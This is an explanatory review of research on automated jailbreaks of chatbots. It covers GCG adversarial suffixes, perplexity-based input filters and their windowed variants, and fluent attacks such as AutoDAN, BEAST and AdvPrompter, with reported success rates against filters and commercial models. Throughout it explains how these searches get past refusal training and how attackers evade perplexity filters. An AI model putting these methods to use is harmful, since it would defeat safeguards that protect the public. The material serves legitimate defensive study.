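# Perplexity filters, gibberish adversarial suffixes and the value of gradients in text attacks

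## What optimized suffixes are and how perplexity measures them

Companies that offer chatbots train their language models to refuse certain requests, such as a request for instructions to build a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets the harmful answer out of the model anyway. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, but since 2023 researchers have also had reliable programs that search for them. The best-known of these programs produce an adversarial suffix, a string of text that the attacker appends to an otherwise unchanged request. A suffix found by such a search is called an optimized suffix, and it usually looks like nonsense made up of word fragments, stray punctuation and bits of code. Defenders could therefore use a language model to compute how improbable each incoming prompt is and reject the improbable ones. This score is called perplexity, and the check is called a perplexity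 filter.

### Tokens, refusals and the aim of a suffix

Language models process text as tokens, which are short chunks, often a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary of many thousands. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A chatbot writes its reply by using these probabilities to pick a token, adding it to the sequence and repeating. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it.

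The attack and the filter both use this arithmetic. The attack computes the probability of a reply given the prompt, while the filter computes the probability of the prompt itself.

Refusal training is a late stage of a model's development, in which developers use examples and human ratings to make a refusal the most probable reply to a harmful request. The model can still produce the harmful text but is less likely to. An attacker therefore needs to find an input that makes the harmful text more likely again.

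Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, did this by targeting only the first few words of the reply. They optimized the suffix to make the model open with a sentence that agrees to help and restates the request. Once a reply has begun that way, the most probable continuation tends to be the harmful content. A search for one specific harmful answer would tie the attack to a single wording, when many would do, and to a single request, when the attacker would like one suffix to work for all of them. A search that targeted only the first word could settle on a suffix that cancels the original request and asks for something harmless, and the model would agree to that.

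### The GCG search

The search method in that paper is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. It needs a number to minimize, called the loss, and the loss here is the improbability of the compliant opening:

$$\mathcal{L}(\text{prompt}) = -\log p(\text{compliant opening} \mid \text{prompt})$$

The prompt includes the request, which stays fixed, and the suffix, which the search may change. A loss near zero means the model will almost certainly begin by agreeing.

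Attacks on image classifiers minimize such a loss by changing pixel values slightly at each step. Text does not allow this, because there is no token one percent of the way from "cat" to "dog". Trying every replacement at every position would take too much computation, since each trial requires running the model. GCG instead uses the gradient, the rate at which the loss would change if the model's input numbers changed slightly. It represents each token as a list of zeros with a single one marking the token's place in the vocabulary, and takes the gradient with respect to that list. One such computation roughly estimates how much each swap would help, for every position in the suffix and every token in the vocabulary.

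The estimate is poor because the gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and swapping a token is a large change. GCG therefore uses the estimate only to shortlist promising replacements. It then runs the model on a random sample of the shortlisted swaps to get the true loss for each, keeps the best one, and repeats the process from the new suffix.

GCG worked far better than earlier methods at making a model output an exact harmful string. It succeeded on 88% of strings with Vicuna-7B, an open model, and on 57% with Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. Two older methods, PEZ and GBDA, scored zero on both. AutoPrompt, GCG's nearest relative, reached 25% and 3%. It differs from GCG mainly in that it picks one position in the suffix before trying any swaps. All four methods use gradients, so the gap comes from how each search uses them.

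Zou and colleagues also found that suffixes optimized on open models transferred to commercial chatbots whose internals they could not see. They counted a request as a success if at least one of several suffixes worked. By this measure, they got harmful answers to 86.6% of 388 test requests from GPT-3.5 and 46.9% from GPT-4, but only 2.1% from Claude 2. They suspected that the OpenAI figures were partly due to Vicuna, one of the open models, having been trained on ChatGPT replies.

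### Why the result is gibberish

In the formula above, the suffix appears only to the right of the bar, so the loss depends on how probable the reply is given the suffix, but not on how probable the suffix itself is. The loss therefore doesn't reward tokens that fit the sentence or penalize a fragment of code in the middle of an English phrase. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible suffixes of 20 tokens, and almost none of them are sentences. Nothing steers a search that ranks candidates by this loss alone toward the few that are. *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) also attributes the suffixes' lack of concrete meaning to an objective that doesn't constrain fluency.

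There is some evidence that gibberish prompts can work better than readable ones, besides being more numerous. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) used GCG to find nonsense prompts that make a model produce a chosen text, and compared them with natural prompts for the same text. On the Llama 2 models, the nonsense prompts reached lower loss. If that holds for jailbreaks too, requiring readable text would rule out the attacker's better solutions. However, the experiment covered producing given texts in general, so it is only suggestive about jailbreaks.

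Optimized suffixes sometimes contain legible text. Zou and colleagues printed part of one suffix that included a readable instruction about how to begin the reply, which the search had produced without any human hint. Their informal impression was that legible pieces appeared more often when they optimized against several requests and several models at once. *A Closer Look* introduces an attack called ATLA, which produces strings made largely of formatting tokens. These are still nonsense to a reader but less improbable than GCG's. Because suffixes vary in how improbable they are, a filter needs a way to measure improbability as a number.

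### Perplexity

The formula that Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used for their filter is the standard one. For a text $x$ of $t$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left[-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right]$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gives to token $i$ after seeing the tokens before it. To compute it, take the negative logarithm of each token's probability, average over the text, and raise $e$ to the result. The average before the last step is the log-perplexity, in units called nats per token. A token with a probability of 5% contributes about 3 nats, and one with a probability of 1 in 22,000 contributes about 10.

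A perplexity of 20 means that the text was, on average, as hard for the model to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens at each step. Papers use both perplexity and its natural logarithm, so a threshold of 1,000 in one paper and 6.9 in another are equivalent.

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, regardless of its meaning or intent. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) illustrates this with GPT-2, an openly available OpenAI model from 2019. "This film is good" scores about 137 and "This film is bad" about 237. Adding a second "d" to the end of "good" raises the score to about 1,045, although any reader would still recognize the word. The sentence has only four words, so one improbable ending raises the average sharply.

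The score also depends on which model supplies the probabilities. Alon and Kamfonas used GPT-2 for every prompt, whatever model the prompt was meant to attack. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, used the model under attack, which gives self-perplexity. Self-perplexity can require almost no extra computation, because the model already computes these probabilities in normal operation, as *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out. However, scores from different models are not comparable. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) raises this objection against every perplexity that comes from a large model, and instead uses N-gram statistics, which count how often short runs of tokens occur in a large body of text.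 With runs of two tokens, the measure is bigram perplexity.

### How a long request hides a short suffix

Perplexity is based on an average over tokens, so ordinary text can mask an improbable stretch. If a request of 80 ordinary tokens at 3 nats each is followed by a 20-token suffix at 10 nats each, the whole prompt averages (240 + 200) / 100 = 4.4 nats, a perplexity of about 81. The request alone has a perplexity of about 20. Averaged over only the suffix's tokens, perplexity is about 22,000.

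So a string roughly a thousand times more perplexing than the text around it raises the score of the whole prompt only fourfold, and 81 is lower than GPT-2's score for "This film is good". The effect depends on the length of the request, as the same suffix shows behind requests of other lengths:

| Ordinary tokens before the suffix | Average over the whole prompt (nats) | Perplexity of the whole prompt |
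|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.67 | about 2,140 |
| 80 | 4.40 | about 81 |
| 180 | 3.70 | about 40 |
| 980 | 3.14 | about 23 |

At 980 tokens the suffix has all but vanished: 23 against 20 for clean text.

Real attack prompts behave much like this. *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, a forum post that grew out of a course project, repeated the GPT-2 measurements of Alon and Kamfonas and matched their scores for hand-written jailbreaks to within a fraction of a percent. It then tried to explain why, among prompts with GCG suffixes, the shorter ones score higher. A simple simulation reproduced the pattern, using a request of about 15 tokens at a perplexity of 10 and a suffix of about 28 tokens at a perplexity of 25,000. With those values, the typical prompt scores about 1,700, well above the cutoff of almost exactly 1,000 that Alon and Kamfonas found worked best for their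 data, so the filter catches it. If the request is 20 tokens long and nothing else changes, the score falls below the cutoff.

That margin is rather fragile because it depends on the requests in these attack sets, which are mostly one sentence long, while people who use chatbots often paste in whole documents. The post's set of GCG prompts was smaller than Alon and Kamfonas's but more varied, with some prompts nearly 2,000 tokens long. In that set, prompts with and without a suffix became increasingly hard to tell apart as length approached 1,000 tokens.

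The simulation gives the suffix the same score regardless of the request before it. The post calls this a big assumption, since each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. The averaging is still exact as long as the suffix tokens are scored in their place in the prompt.

An attacker could also shorten the suffix to dilute its effect on the average perplexity further, but *Talking Nonsense* found that longer gibberish prompts were more effective. Defenders have an easier fix in windowed perplexity, which scores short stretches of the prompt separately and takes the highest value, so ordinary text elsewhere cannot lower the score.

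### What the attacker can see

GCG needs gradients, and only someone who can run the model with its parameters at hand can compute them. Many attackers have less than that. Three levels matter here:

- **Gradient access**: the attacker has the model's internals, as with any model whose developer publishes the parameters.
- **Log-probability access**: the attacker sees the probabilities of output tokens, which some commercial interfaces return, but nothing inside the model.
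- **Text-only access**: the attacker sees the replies and nothing else.

An attacker who can see log-probabilities can still tell whether a change to the suffix made the compliant opening more likely, but without the shortlist they have to guess which changes to try. Prompt plus random search (PRS), an attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues, makes random token changes and keeps those that raise the probability of the compliant opening.

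An attacker can have a different level of access to each model. When Zou and colleagues attacked GPT-4, they had gradient access to Vicuna and text-only access to GPT-4. Gradient attacks matter in practice mainly because suffixes optimized on one model can transfer to another. As Jain and colleagues observe, someone who has a model's parameters can retrain it until it stops refusing, and then doesn't need a suffix.

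The usual labels for access are unreliable. "White-box" normally means full access and "black-box" means replies only, but the survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) classifies attacks that need only output probabilities as white-box. It also lists PRS as a gradient-based attack, though PRS uses no gradients. "Gray-box" is even less reliable. Jain and colleagues use it for an attacker who cannot see the language model's parameters or key parts of the defence, such as the filter, while others use it for an attacker with log-probability access. The first usage is partly about knowledge of the defence and the second only about the model, so two papers can both report "gray-box" results from quite different tests.

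How well a perplexity filter works depends heavily on whether the attacker expects it. The GCG suffixes described so far came from a search that ignored filters. An attacker who expects a filter can mount an adaptive attack, for example by adding a fluency objective, which is a term or rule that favours probable text. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model* calls perplexity a de facto constraint on jailbreaks, and many newer attacks already include it in their search.

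This leaves two questions. Can perplexity filters stop attackers who know about them without blocking more ordinary prompts than a chatbot's users would accept? And if the attacker has to write readable text, how much more does access to gradients help than access to log-probabilities or to the replies alone?

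## The case that perplexity filters stop optimized suffixes

Researchers used perplexity to find tampered text about three years before GCG. They were defending against backdoor attacks, in which someone adds doctored examples to a model's training data so that the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in its input. A typical trigger is a rare, meaningless word such as "cf" inserted into an otherwise normal sentence.

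Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, reasoned that a word with no connection to its context makes a sentence less fluent, so deleting it should lower the sentence's perplexity. Their method computes the GPT-2 perplexity of the whole sentence, $p_0$, then deletes each word in turn and computes the perplexity of what remains, $p_i$. The suspicion score of word $i$ is

$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

and the method removes every word whose score exceeds a threshold before passing the sentence on. Across three datasets and five kinds of backdoor, this cut the attack success rate by 56 percentage points on average and cost about one point of accuracy on clean text. It did worse when the trigger was a whole fluent sentence. On movie reviews, with a BERT classifier (an older Google language model), success fell by 24 points for sentence triggers and by 62 for rare words.

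A GCG suffix is usually 20 improbable tokens in a row, so it ought to be easier to spot than a backdoor trigger, which may be a single word.

### Scoring whole prompts with GPT-2

Alon and Kamfonas measured the perplexity of GCG attacks in 2023. They ran the published attack code against Vicuna-7B on 67 harmful requests, which produced 1,407 prompts in 50 hours on one data-centre GPU. They counted a prompt as an attack whether or not it would have worked, because a defender wants to find malicious users even when they fail. However, they treated prompts that still had the row of exclamation marks the search starts from as harmless, because these had a perplexity below 18 and did nothing in testing. All the others had a perplexity above 200, and nearly 90% of the whole set had one above 1,000.

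For comparison, they collected about 175,000 ordinary prompts from public datasets, including conversations with GPT-4, questions about a passage and coding requests. Prompts in proper English generally had low perplexity, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were single words or short phrases, and others contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English.

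This overlap is the trouble with a plain threshold. Alon and Kamfonas measured it with the F2 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, with recall $R$, the share of attacks that get flagged, and gives recall more weight:

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

The best perplexity cutoff, about 1,000, had an F2 score of 87.2% on prompts held back for testing, while a cutoff of 400 scored 83.3%. Nearly all the suffix prompts lie above 400, so the lower cutoff misses very few of them, and its lower score must come from flagging ordinary prompts. The F2 scores imply that about four in ten of the prompts flagged at 400 were ordinary. These were only about 1% of the ordinary prompts in the test, but attacks made up less than 1% of all the prompts, so even a small error rate produces nearly as many false alarms as correct detections.

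Prompt length turned out to separate the two groups. A prompt with a suffix is fairly long, because the attacker adds the suffix to a complete request, while many of the ordinary prompts with huge scores were very short. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on just two numbers, perplexity and length in tokens. They used LightGBM, a program that builds many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. On the test prompts the results were:

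| Method | F2, all attacks | F2, suffix attacks only |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Classifier on perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

The classifier caught 355 of 359 suffix prompts but missed all 23 hand-written jailbreaks, which accounts for the gap between its two F2 scores. Those scores are consistent only if it wrongly flagged about one of the roughly 26,000 ordinary prompts in the test set. A defender of the filter can accept those misses, since the claim covers only optimized suffixes. These suffixes matter because a program can generate them without human effort.

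The classifier had an easy version of the problem, because the suffixes in its training and test data came from the same code, attacking the same model with the same default settings. Alon and Kamfonas note that more search time could change the scores, and that they would have liked prompts that better reflect what people send to chatbots. An attacker who knew that the classifier's second feature was prompt length could also change that length.

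### Scoring short windows

Jain and colleagues tried two filters, neither of which needs examples of attacks to set its cutoff. They started from AdvBench, the 520 harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published with GCG. The first filter rejects any prompt whose self-perplexity, computed over the whole prompt, is higher than that of every request in AdvBench. The AdvBench requests therefore always pass on their own. The model is supposed to refuse those, so the filter only has to catch what an attacker adds to them.

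Their second, windowed filter splits the prompt into chunks of 10 tokens and rejects it if any chunk has a higher perplexity than any chunk in AdvBench. This deals with the dilution problem described earlier, because a 20-token suffix always fills at least one complete chunk, however long the request. At 10 nats per token, that chunk would have a perplexity of about 22,000.

They optimized 20-token suffixes jointly on two open models, Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B, and tested them on those two and three other open models of about the same size. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a list of stock refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry". The table shows their detection results alongside the success rates for the same kind of request with no suffix, which they reported for three of the models.

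| Model | Success, plain request | Success with suffix, no filter | Suffixes past whole-prompt filter | Suffixes past windowed filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5–6% | 79% | 0% | 0% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31% | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 78% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| ChatGLM-6B | – | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| MPT-7B-Chat | – | 12% | 0% | 0% |

The suffix made Vicuna and Guanaco much more compliant, and either filter eliminated the increase. The results for the other three models are less informative. Falcon already answered 78% of the plain requests, and the suffix made it slightly less compliant. ChatGLM and MPT mostly resisted the suffixes without a filter. The pass rates are still evidence for all five models, because they depend on the probability each model assigns to the suffix, not on whether the suffix works. However, the cutoffs are strict and blocked somewhat under one in ten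 ordinary prompts on average.

Fixed chunks leave a gap for shorter suffixes. A 10-token suffix that straddles two chunks shares each one with ordinary text, which lowers both scores. If the suffix averages 10 nats per token and the request averages 3, an even split gives each chunk 6.5 nats, a perplexity of about 665 instead of 22,000. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) evaluates its attack against a version that closes this gap with a sliding window, which starts a new window at every token:

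$$S = \max_j \frac{s_j + s_{j+1} + \dots + s_{j+w-1}}{w}$$

Here $s_j$ is the negative log-probability of token $j$ and $w$ is the window length, so $S$ is the log-perplexity of the most improbable window. The filter blocks the prompt if $S$ exceeds the cutoff. Some window will line up with the suffix wherever the suffix is in the prompt. Computing $S$ takes hardly any more computation than scoring fixed chunks, because one run of the scoring model gives every token's probability and the rest is averaging. A 5-token suffix would still share a 10-token window with at least five ordinary tokens.

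### When the attacker optimizes against the filter

Jain and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows exactly how the filter works and has full access to the model. This attacker adds a fluency objective to GCG's loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-a)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}$$

The first term is GCG's usual loss. The second measures the perplexity of the prompt, and $a$ sets the balance between them. At $a = 0$ this is plain GCG, and at $a = 1$ the search only minimizes perplexity. They tried several values of $a$ on 100 AdvBench requests.

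At $a = 0.1$, the search lowered perplexity enough that nearly all the attacks passed the whole-prompt filter and about 20% passed the windowed one. But the suffixes had mostly stopped working as jailbreaks. Their success rate had fallen to about that of a harmful request with no suffix, and at higher values of $a$ it was lower still.

Jain and colleagues attribute the attacks' failure to the search method. In an attack on an image classifier, each of thousands of pixels can change by any small amount. An attacker who adds a second goal, such as fooling a detector, has so many possible adjustments that the search usually satisfies both, and attackers have so far broken the detectors built for images. A suffix has only about 20 positions, and each must hold a whole token from a fixed list. Swaps that make the compliant opening more likely often add an odd token, and swaps that make the text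 smoother often undo progress on the opening. GCG changes one token at a time and tests only a sample of the possible swaps, so it rarely finds one that helps with both goals.

GCG did better against a defence in which a second model paraphrases each prompt before the chatbot receives it. Paraphrasing usually destroys the suffix, but with full access to the paraphrasing model, GCG found an input that made it return a chosen 10-token adversarial string word for word. So GCG could get around one simple defence, and its failure against the perplexity filter comes from having to jailbreak the chatbot and keep perplexity low at the same time, two goals that conflict.

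That explanation also limits the conclusion. The experiment showed that GCG, with the computation it had, couldn't find readable text that made these models comply. Such text exists, since people had already written readable jailbreaks by hand, so a stronger search method might find it and get past the filter. Jain and colleagues write that text optimizers might soon improve or might not, and they list whether stronger ones can be built as the most important open question.

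### Shorter suffixes

Another way to lower the perplexity is to add less gibberish. Jain and colleagues kept $a = 0.1$ and varied the length of the suffix:

| Suffix length | Average success rate | Share past the 10-token windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% |
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% |

The 10-token suffix was best on both counts. This result is the weakest part of the case for the filter, because its 52% success rate is well above what plain requests achieved on Vicuna or Guanaco, so the search did help at this length. It also goes against the expectation that longer suffixes are stronger. Jain and colleagues suggest this may be because each extra token multiplies the number of possible suffixes, while a search with a fixed budget can test only so many.

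To succeed, an attack must both pass the filter and obtain an answer. If the two were independent, about 17% of the 10-token attacks and about 5% of the 20-token ones would do both. Independence is a guess, and the most fluent suffixes may well be the least effective. Even if every suffix that passed also worked, the joint rate could not exceed 32%.

Those rates are for a single attempt, though. An attacker with the filter's scoring model and cutoff can generate ten suffixes, check them all privately, and send only one that passes. The filter makes the attack more work for that attacker but doesn't prevent it.

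### Why raising the price might be enough

Jain and colleagues argue that the amount of computation an attack needs is what matters for language models. Their attacks used 513,000 model evaluations across two models, the same number as Zou and colleagues used. They estimate that GCG needs five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers, where a single gradient computation can be enough, and crafting one suffix can take hours on several GPUs. A defence that multiplies the computation required is therefore worth having even if a determined attacker could eventually beat it.

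Jain and colleagues also doubt that attackers with full access to a model are the main concern, since they can simply retrain it to stop refusing. An attacker who needs a suffix is usually attacking a commercial chatbot from outside, and doesn't know which model scores the prompts, how long the windows are or where the cutoff lies. They point out that Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID also rely largely on secret parameters, although this kind of security has a poor reputation among researchers. An attacker could still learn something about a hidden filter by sending prompts and watching which ones it rejects, which their experiments do not test.

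A filter also doesn't have to reject the prompts it flags. Jain and colleagues thought that rejecting so many ordinary prompts would be untenable, and suggested sending flagged prompts to another defence or using the flags to identify malicious users. Paraphrasing is well suited to be that second defence. By itself it cut the success of GCG suffixes from 79% to 5% on Vicuna and from 96% to 33% on Guanaco, close to the rates for requests without a suffix. It also lowered the quality of replies to ordinary prompts by about 10% on Vicuna and 15% on Guanaco. If only flagged prompts are paraphrased, most users avoid this loss of quality, and a person whose ordinary prompt is flagged gets a slightly worse answer instead of none.

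### Results since 2023

These experiments are three years old, and the target models were small and in some cases hardly refused anything. These limitations affect the adaptive test more than the detection test. But GCG failed to produce suffixes that were both fluent and successful even on models that are easy to jailbreak, and there's no obvious reason the task should be easier on models that refuse more firmly. Detection mostly depends on whether GCG suffixes still look improbable, which later papers have measured on newer models.

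Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Say No*, computed the average perplexity of GCG prompts and compared it with the average for Wikipedia text, scoring both with the model under attack:

| Model | Wikipedia text | GCG prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 402 | 7,986 | 20 |
| Vicuna | 114 | 8,944 | 78 |
| Mistral v0.2 | 183 | 56,490 | 309 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 2,277 | 117,898 | 52 |

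The gap is large for every model, but the scale varies widely. A cutoff of 1,000, about the best for GPT-2, would be far too low for Mistral v0.3, which gives Wikipedia text an average perplexity of more than 2,000. Recomputing the cutoff for each scoring model, as Jain and colleagues do, avoids the problem. The comparison with Wikipedia also favors the filter, because its articles are longer and better edited than most chatbot prompts. In addition, a few extreme values can pull up an average of perplexities.

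Harmful requests without a suffix are a closer comparison. *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025), which studies attacks on groups of models that debate an answer, reports that AdvBench requests have perplexities from about 5.6 to 320, while most of its GCG-based prompts against Llama 2 score above 6,000. Any cutoff between 320 and 6,000 would let through all of these plain requests and stop most of these attacks.

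*Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) pooled the prompts from GCG and three other automated attacks, scored them with the open model Qwen2.5-7B and discarded the 20% with the highest perplexity. The counts imply 1,040 prompts per attack, so 832 were discarded, 827 of them from GCG. A cut of that size had to leave at least 208 GCG prompts, and it left 213. Of those 213, 61 produced a harmful answer, about 6% of the GCG prompts in the pool. Perplexity therefore separated GCG prompts from the others almost perfectly. But the test included no ordinary prompts, so it doesn't show how many of them such a cutoff would block.

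Attack papers from 2026 still test against input filters. In *SlotGCG*, Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) place the gibberish tokens at several points in the prompt instead of only at the end, and report a success rate 42% higher than baseline attacks when the defence filters the input. That figure covers input filters as a group, so it doesn't show how either kind of attack performs against a perplexity filter alone. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) tests attacks against several defences, including the filter from Jain and colleagues, with GPT-2 as the scoring model and the cutoff at the highest score among the plain harmful requests. The paper says this keeps false positives on natural requests at zero, but the rule guarantees that only for the harmful requests used to set the cutoff.

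Most of the recent figures come from papers that propose a new attack, which gives their writers a reason to present GCG as easy to filter. In *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, for example, Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) justify their own method partly by saying that existing defences easily detect GCG suffixes. This motive probably matters little, because groups using different models and cutoffs keep finding the same thing, and anyone with a small language model can check it. The adaptive result of 2023 has held up less well. Turbal and colleagues included a perplexity penalty in their search and report the highest success rate among the attacks they compared. They also report that perplexity filters detect their prompts less often than those of other methods.

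## The case that readable attacks defeat the filters

Many hand-written jailbreaks are in ordinary English, and a made-up story or a false job description can be as predictable as any other text. Most of the hand-written jailbreaks in *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy* have a GPT-2 perplexity between 20 and 60, with a few outliers up to about 150. Normal text falls in the same range, far below the cutoff of about 1,000 that worked best against GCG. So some working jailbreaks will get past any cutoff a defender is likely to choose.

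Critics of the filters argue that programs can now write readable jailbreaks in any quantity. If every readable jailbreak took a person's time and ingenuity, a defender could tolerate a filter that missed them. Companies can also block known hand-written prompts one by one, since there are only so many and people tend to post them online. But a search that favours probable text can even produce attacks with lower perplexity than the typical user's prompt, and a cutoff low enough to stop those would also reject most of what users write. On this view, the large perplexity gap between GCG suffixes and ordinary text is specific to GCG's search program.

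### Three kinds of fluency objective

Attack designers have three main ways to make an automated search produce readable text. They add a penalty for improbable text to the loss, restrict the search to probable tokens, or have a language model write candidate texts and keep the ones that work.

With a penalty, the search trades fluency against effect. Jain and colleagues added a perplexity term to GCG, and the resulting suffixes almost always passed the whole-prompt filter but mostly stopped working. Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Student-Teacher Redteaming*, built a stronger version. They compute the penalty with several language models, so that the search cannot exploit the quirks of one. A second penalty discourages repetition, to which language models assign a high probability although a reader would notice it at once. They also changed the goal of the attack to finding a prompt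 that makes the target model behave like a copy that they have retrained to comply. The attacker therefore already has a compliant model, so the prompts matter mainly if they also work on models that the attacker cannot retrain.

*COLD-Attack* (2024) adds GCG's loss and the other constraints on the text into one sum, called an energy function. The search keeps a score for every token in the vocabulary at each position and adjusts these scores using gradients and random noise, rather than swapping tokens. A language model then helps convert the scores into text. Without its guidance the text is typically not fluent, so the energy function alone was not enough here either.

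An attack can exclude improbable tokens from its search. BEAST, a 2024 attack by Sadasivan and colleagues, builds a suffix from left to right. At each step, it draws candidates from the tokens the target model considers probable and keeps the partial suffixes that make a compliant opening most likely. The attacker can widen the range of tokens to make the attack more effective or narrow it to make the suffix more readable. BEAST needs the target's token probabilities but not its gradients.

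Language models normally write fluent text, so the attacks they write are fluent too. AdvPrompter (Paulus et al., 2024) is a model trained to write a suffix for any request it receives. The training program searches for suffixes that make the target more likely to comply, then retrains AdvPrompter on the best ones. This requires the target's log-probabilities but not its gradients. *GASP* (2024) presents a generator that needs only the target's replies. Its suffixes had consistently low perplexity under several different scoring models. This makes it less likely that attackers will fail because they don't know which model scores their prompts, since text that is probable under one model is often probable under others.

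AutoDAN, by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), falls between a penalty and a rule on tokens. Liu and colleagues gave another attack the same name, so the two are distinguished as AutoDAN (Zhu) and AutoDAN (Liu). AutoDAN (Liu) is a genetic algorithm that starts from hand-written jailbreaks, recombines and alters them, and keeps the most effective ones. It uses no gradients, whereas AutoDAN (Zhu) uses them and builds its prompts from scratch.

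| Attack | Source of fluency | Goal of the search | Access to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and Sklar | Penalty from several models | Imitating a copy retrained to comply | Gradient access |
| *COLD-Attack* | Energy function, then decoding guided by a language model | Compliant opening | Gradient access |
| AutoDAN (Zhu) | Penalty on each token, also used for shortlisting | Compliant opening | Gradient access |
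| BEAST | Rule that admits only probable tokens | Compliant opening | Log-probability access |
| AdvPrompter | Trained model writes the suffix | Compliant opening | Log-probability access |
| *GASP* | Model writes the suffix | Harmful reply | Text-only access |

The access listed is for the model that the search runs against, which need not be the chatbot that the attacker finally targets.

### Why AutoDAN (Zhu) found readable text where GCG had not

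Zhu and colleagues offer two explanations for GCG's trouble with readable text. First, GCG edits a suffix of fixed length, and changing an early token can alter the meaning of everything after it. Second, GCG shortlists replacement tokens using only the gradient of the attack loss, and applies the fluency penalty later, when it compares the shortlisted candidates. Zhu and colleagues examined one such shortlist and found that nearly all its tokens were unreadable, so few readable candidates remained when the penalty was applied.

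AutoDAN (Zhu) writes one token at a time from left to right, and fluency counts both in the shortlist and in the final comparison. In the final comparison, a candidate token $x$ gets the score

$$w \log p(\text{compliant opening} \mid \text{prompt}, x) + \log p(x \mid \text{prompt})$$

The first term is GCG's objective, the second measures how probable the token is after the text so far, and $w$ sets the balance. Because the second term is a log-probability, the effect of $w$ depends on the context. If twenty tokens are about equally likely to come next, their log-probabilities are all near −3, so the attack term determines which is chosen. After a phrase like "in front", one token might have a probability of 95% and the others 0.1% or less. The log-probabilities then differ by almost 7, and the search picks an unlikely token only if the attack term makes up that difference. The search therefore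 steers the text mostly where several next tokens are plausible.

The resulting suffixes began to look like human jailbreaks. Some set the request in a fictional world, some asked for the answer in another language, and others gave detailed formatting instructions. The objective does not refer to these tactics, and the search used no human examples.

Jain and colleagues attributed GCG's failure in their adaptive test to the small number of adjustments that text allows. But AutoDAN (Zhu) succeeds with the same tokens and much the same two goals, jailbreaking the model and keeping perplexity low, so a good part of that failure came from the way GCG searches.

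### AutoDAN (Zhu) against a filter

Zhu and colleagues tested the attack against a filter that used Vicuna-13B to score prompts. The filter computed perplexity over only the suffix's tokens, an advantage no deployed filter would have, since it isn't told where the request ends and the suffix begins. They set the cutoff at 884, which flagged 10% of more than 20,000 user prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. They optimized each suffix on 25 AdvBench requests, tested it on another 25, and averaged the results over five runs. The table shows success rates on the test requests before and after the filter.

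| Model | Plain request | GCG | GCG with a perplexity penalty | AutoDAN (Zhu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 4% | 96% → 0% | 87% → 21% | 88% → 88% |
| Guanaco-7B | 28% | 96% → 0% | 87% → 70% | 89% → 89% |
| Pythia-12B | 84% | 100% → 0% | 94% → 79% | 96% → 96% |

The Vicuna results are the clearest evidence, because the model refused nearly all the plain requests. Pythia answered most of them, so its row shows which suffixes pass the filter but little about how much they help the attack.

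The suffixes that AutoDAN (Zhu) generated for Vicuna had an average perplexity of 12, while the median user prompt scored 126. To push the attack's success rate below 60%, the filter would have had to flag more than 90% of ordinary prompts. This is the critics' best evidence because it covers every possible cutoff for that scoring model, not just the one Zhu and colleagues chose.

They also found that readable suffixes could generalize better. On Vicuna, a readable suffix optimized on a single request worked on 78% of the other requests, compared with 44% for plain GCG. But on Guanaco, penalized GCG did as well as AutoDAN (Zhu), at about 70%, and on Pythia plain GCG did better. *Talking Nonsense* suggests that gibberish may still reach a lower loss on the request it was built for, but readable text isn't necessarily worse for an attacker who wants one suffix for many requests.

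Zhu and colleagues then sent suffixes optimized on Vicuna-7B to GPT-3.5 on Microsoft's Azure service. They applied their perplexity filter first, and Azure applied its own filters for harmful prompts and replies. The table gives the share of attempts that passed each stage.

| Stage, GPT-3.5 | GCG | GCG with a perplexity penalty | AutoDAN (Zhu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the perplexity filter | 0% | 33% | 100% |
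| Also passed Azure's prompt filter | 0% | 26% | 79% |
| Also got past the model's refusals | 0% | 8% | 66% |
| Also passed Azure's reply filter | 0% | 8% | 59% |

Against GPT-4, AutoDAN (Zhu) succeeded in 29% of attempts before the reply filter, and both versions of GCG in none.

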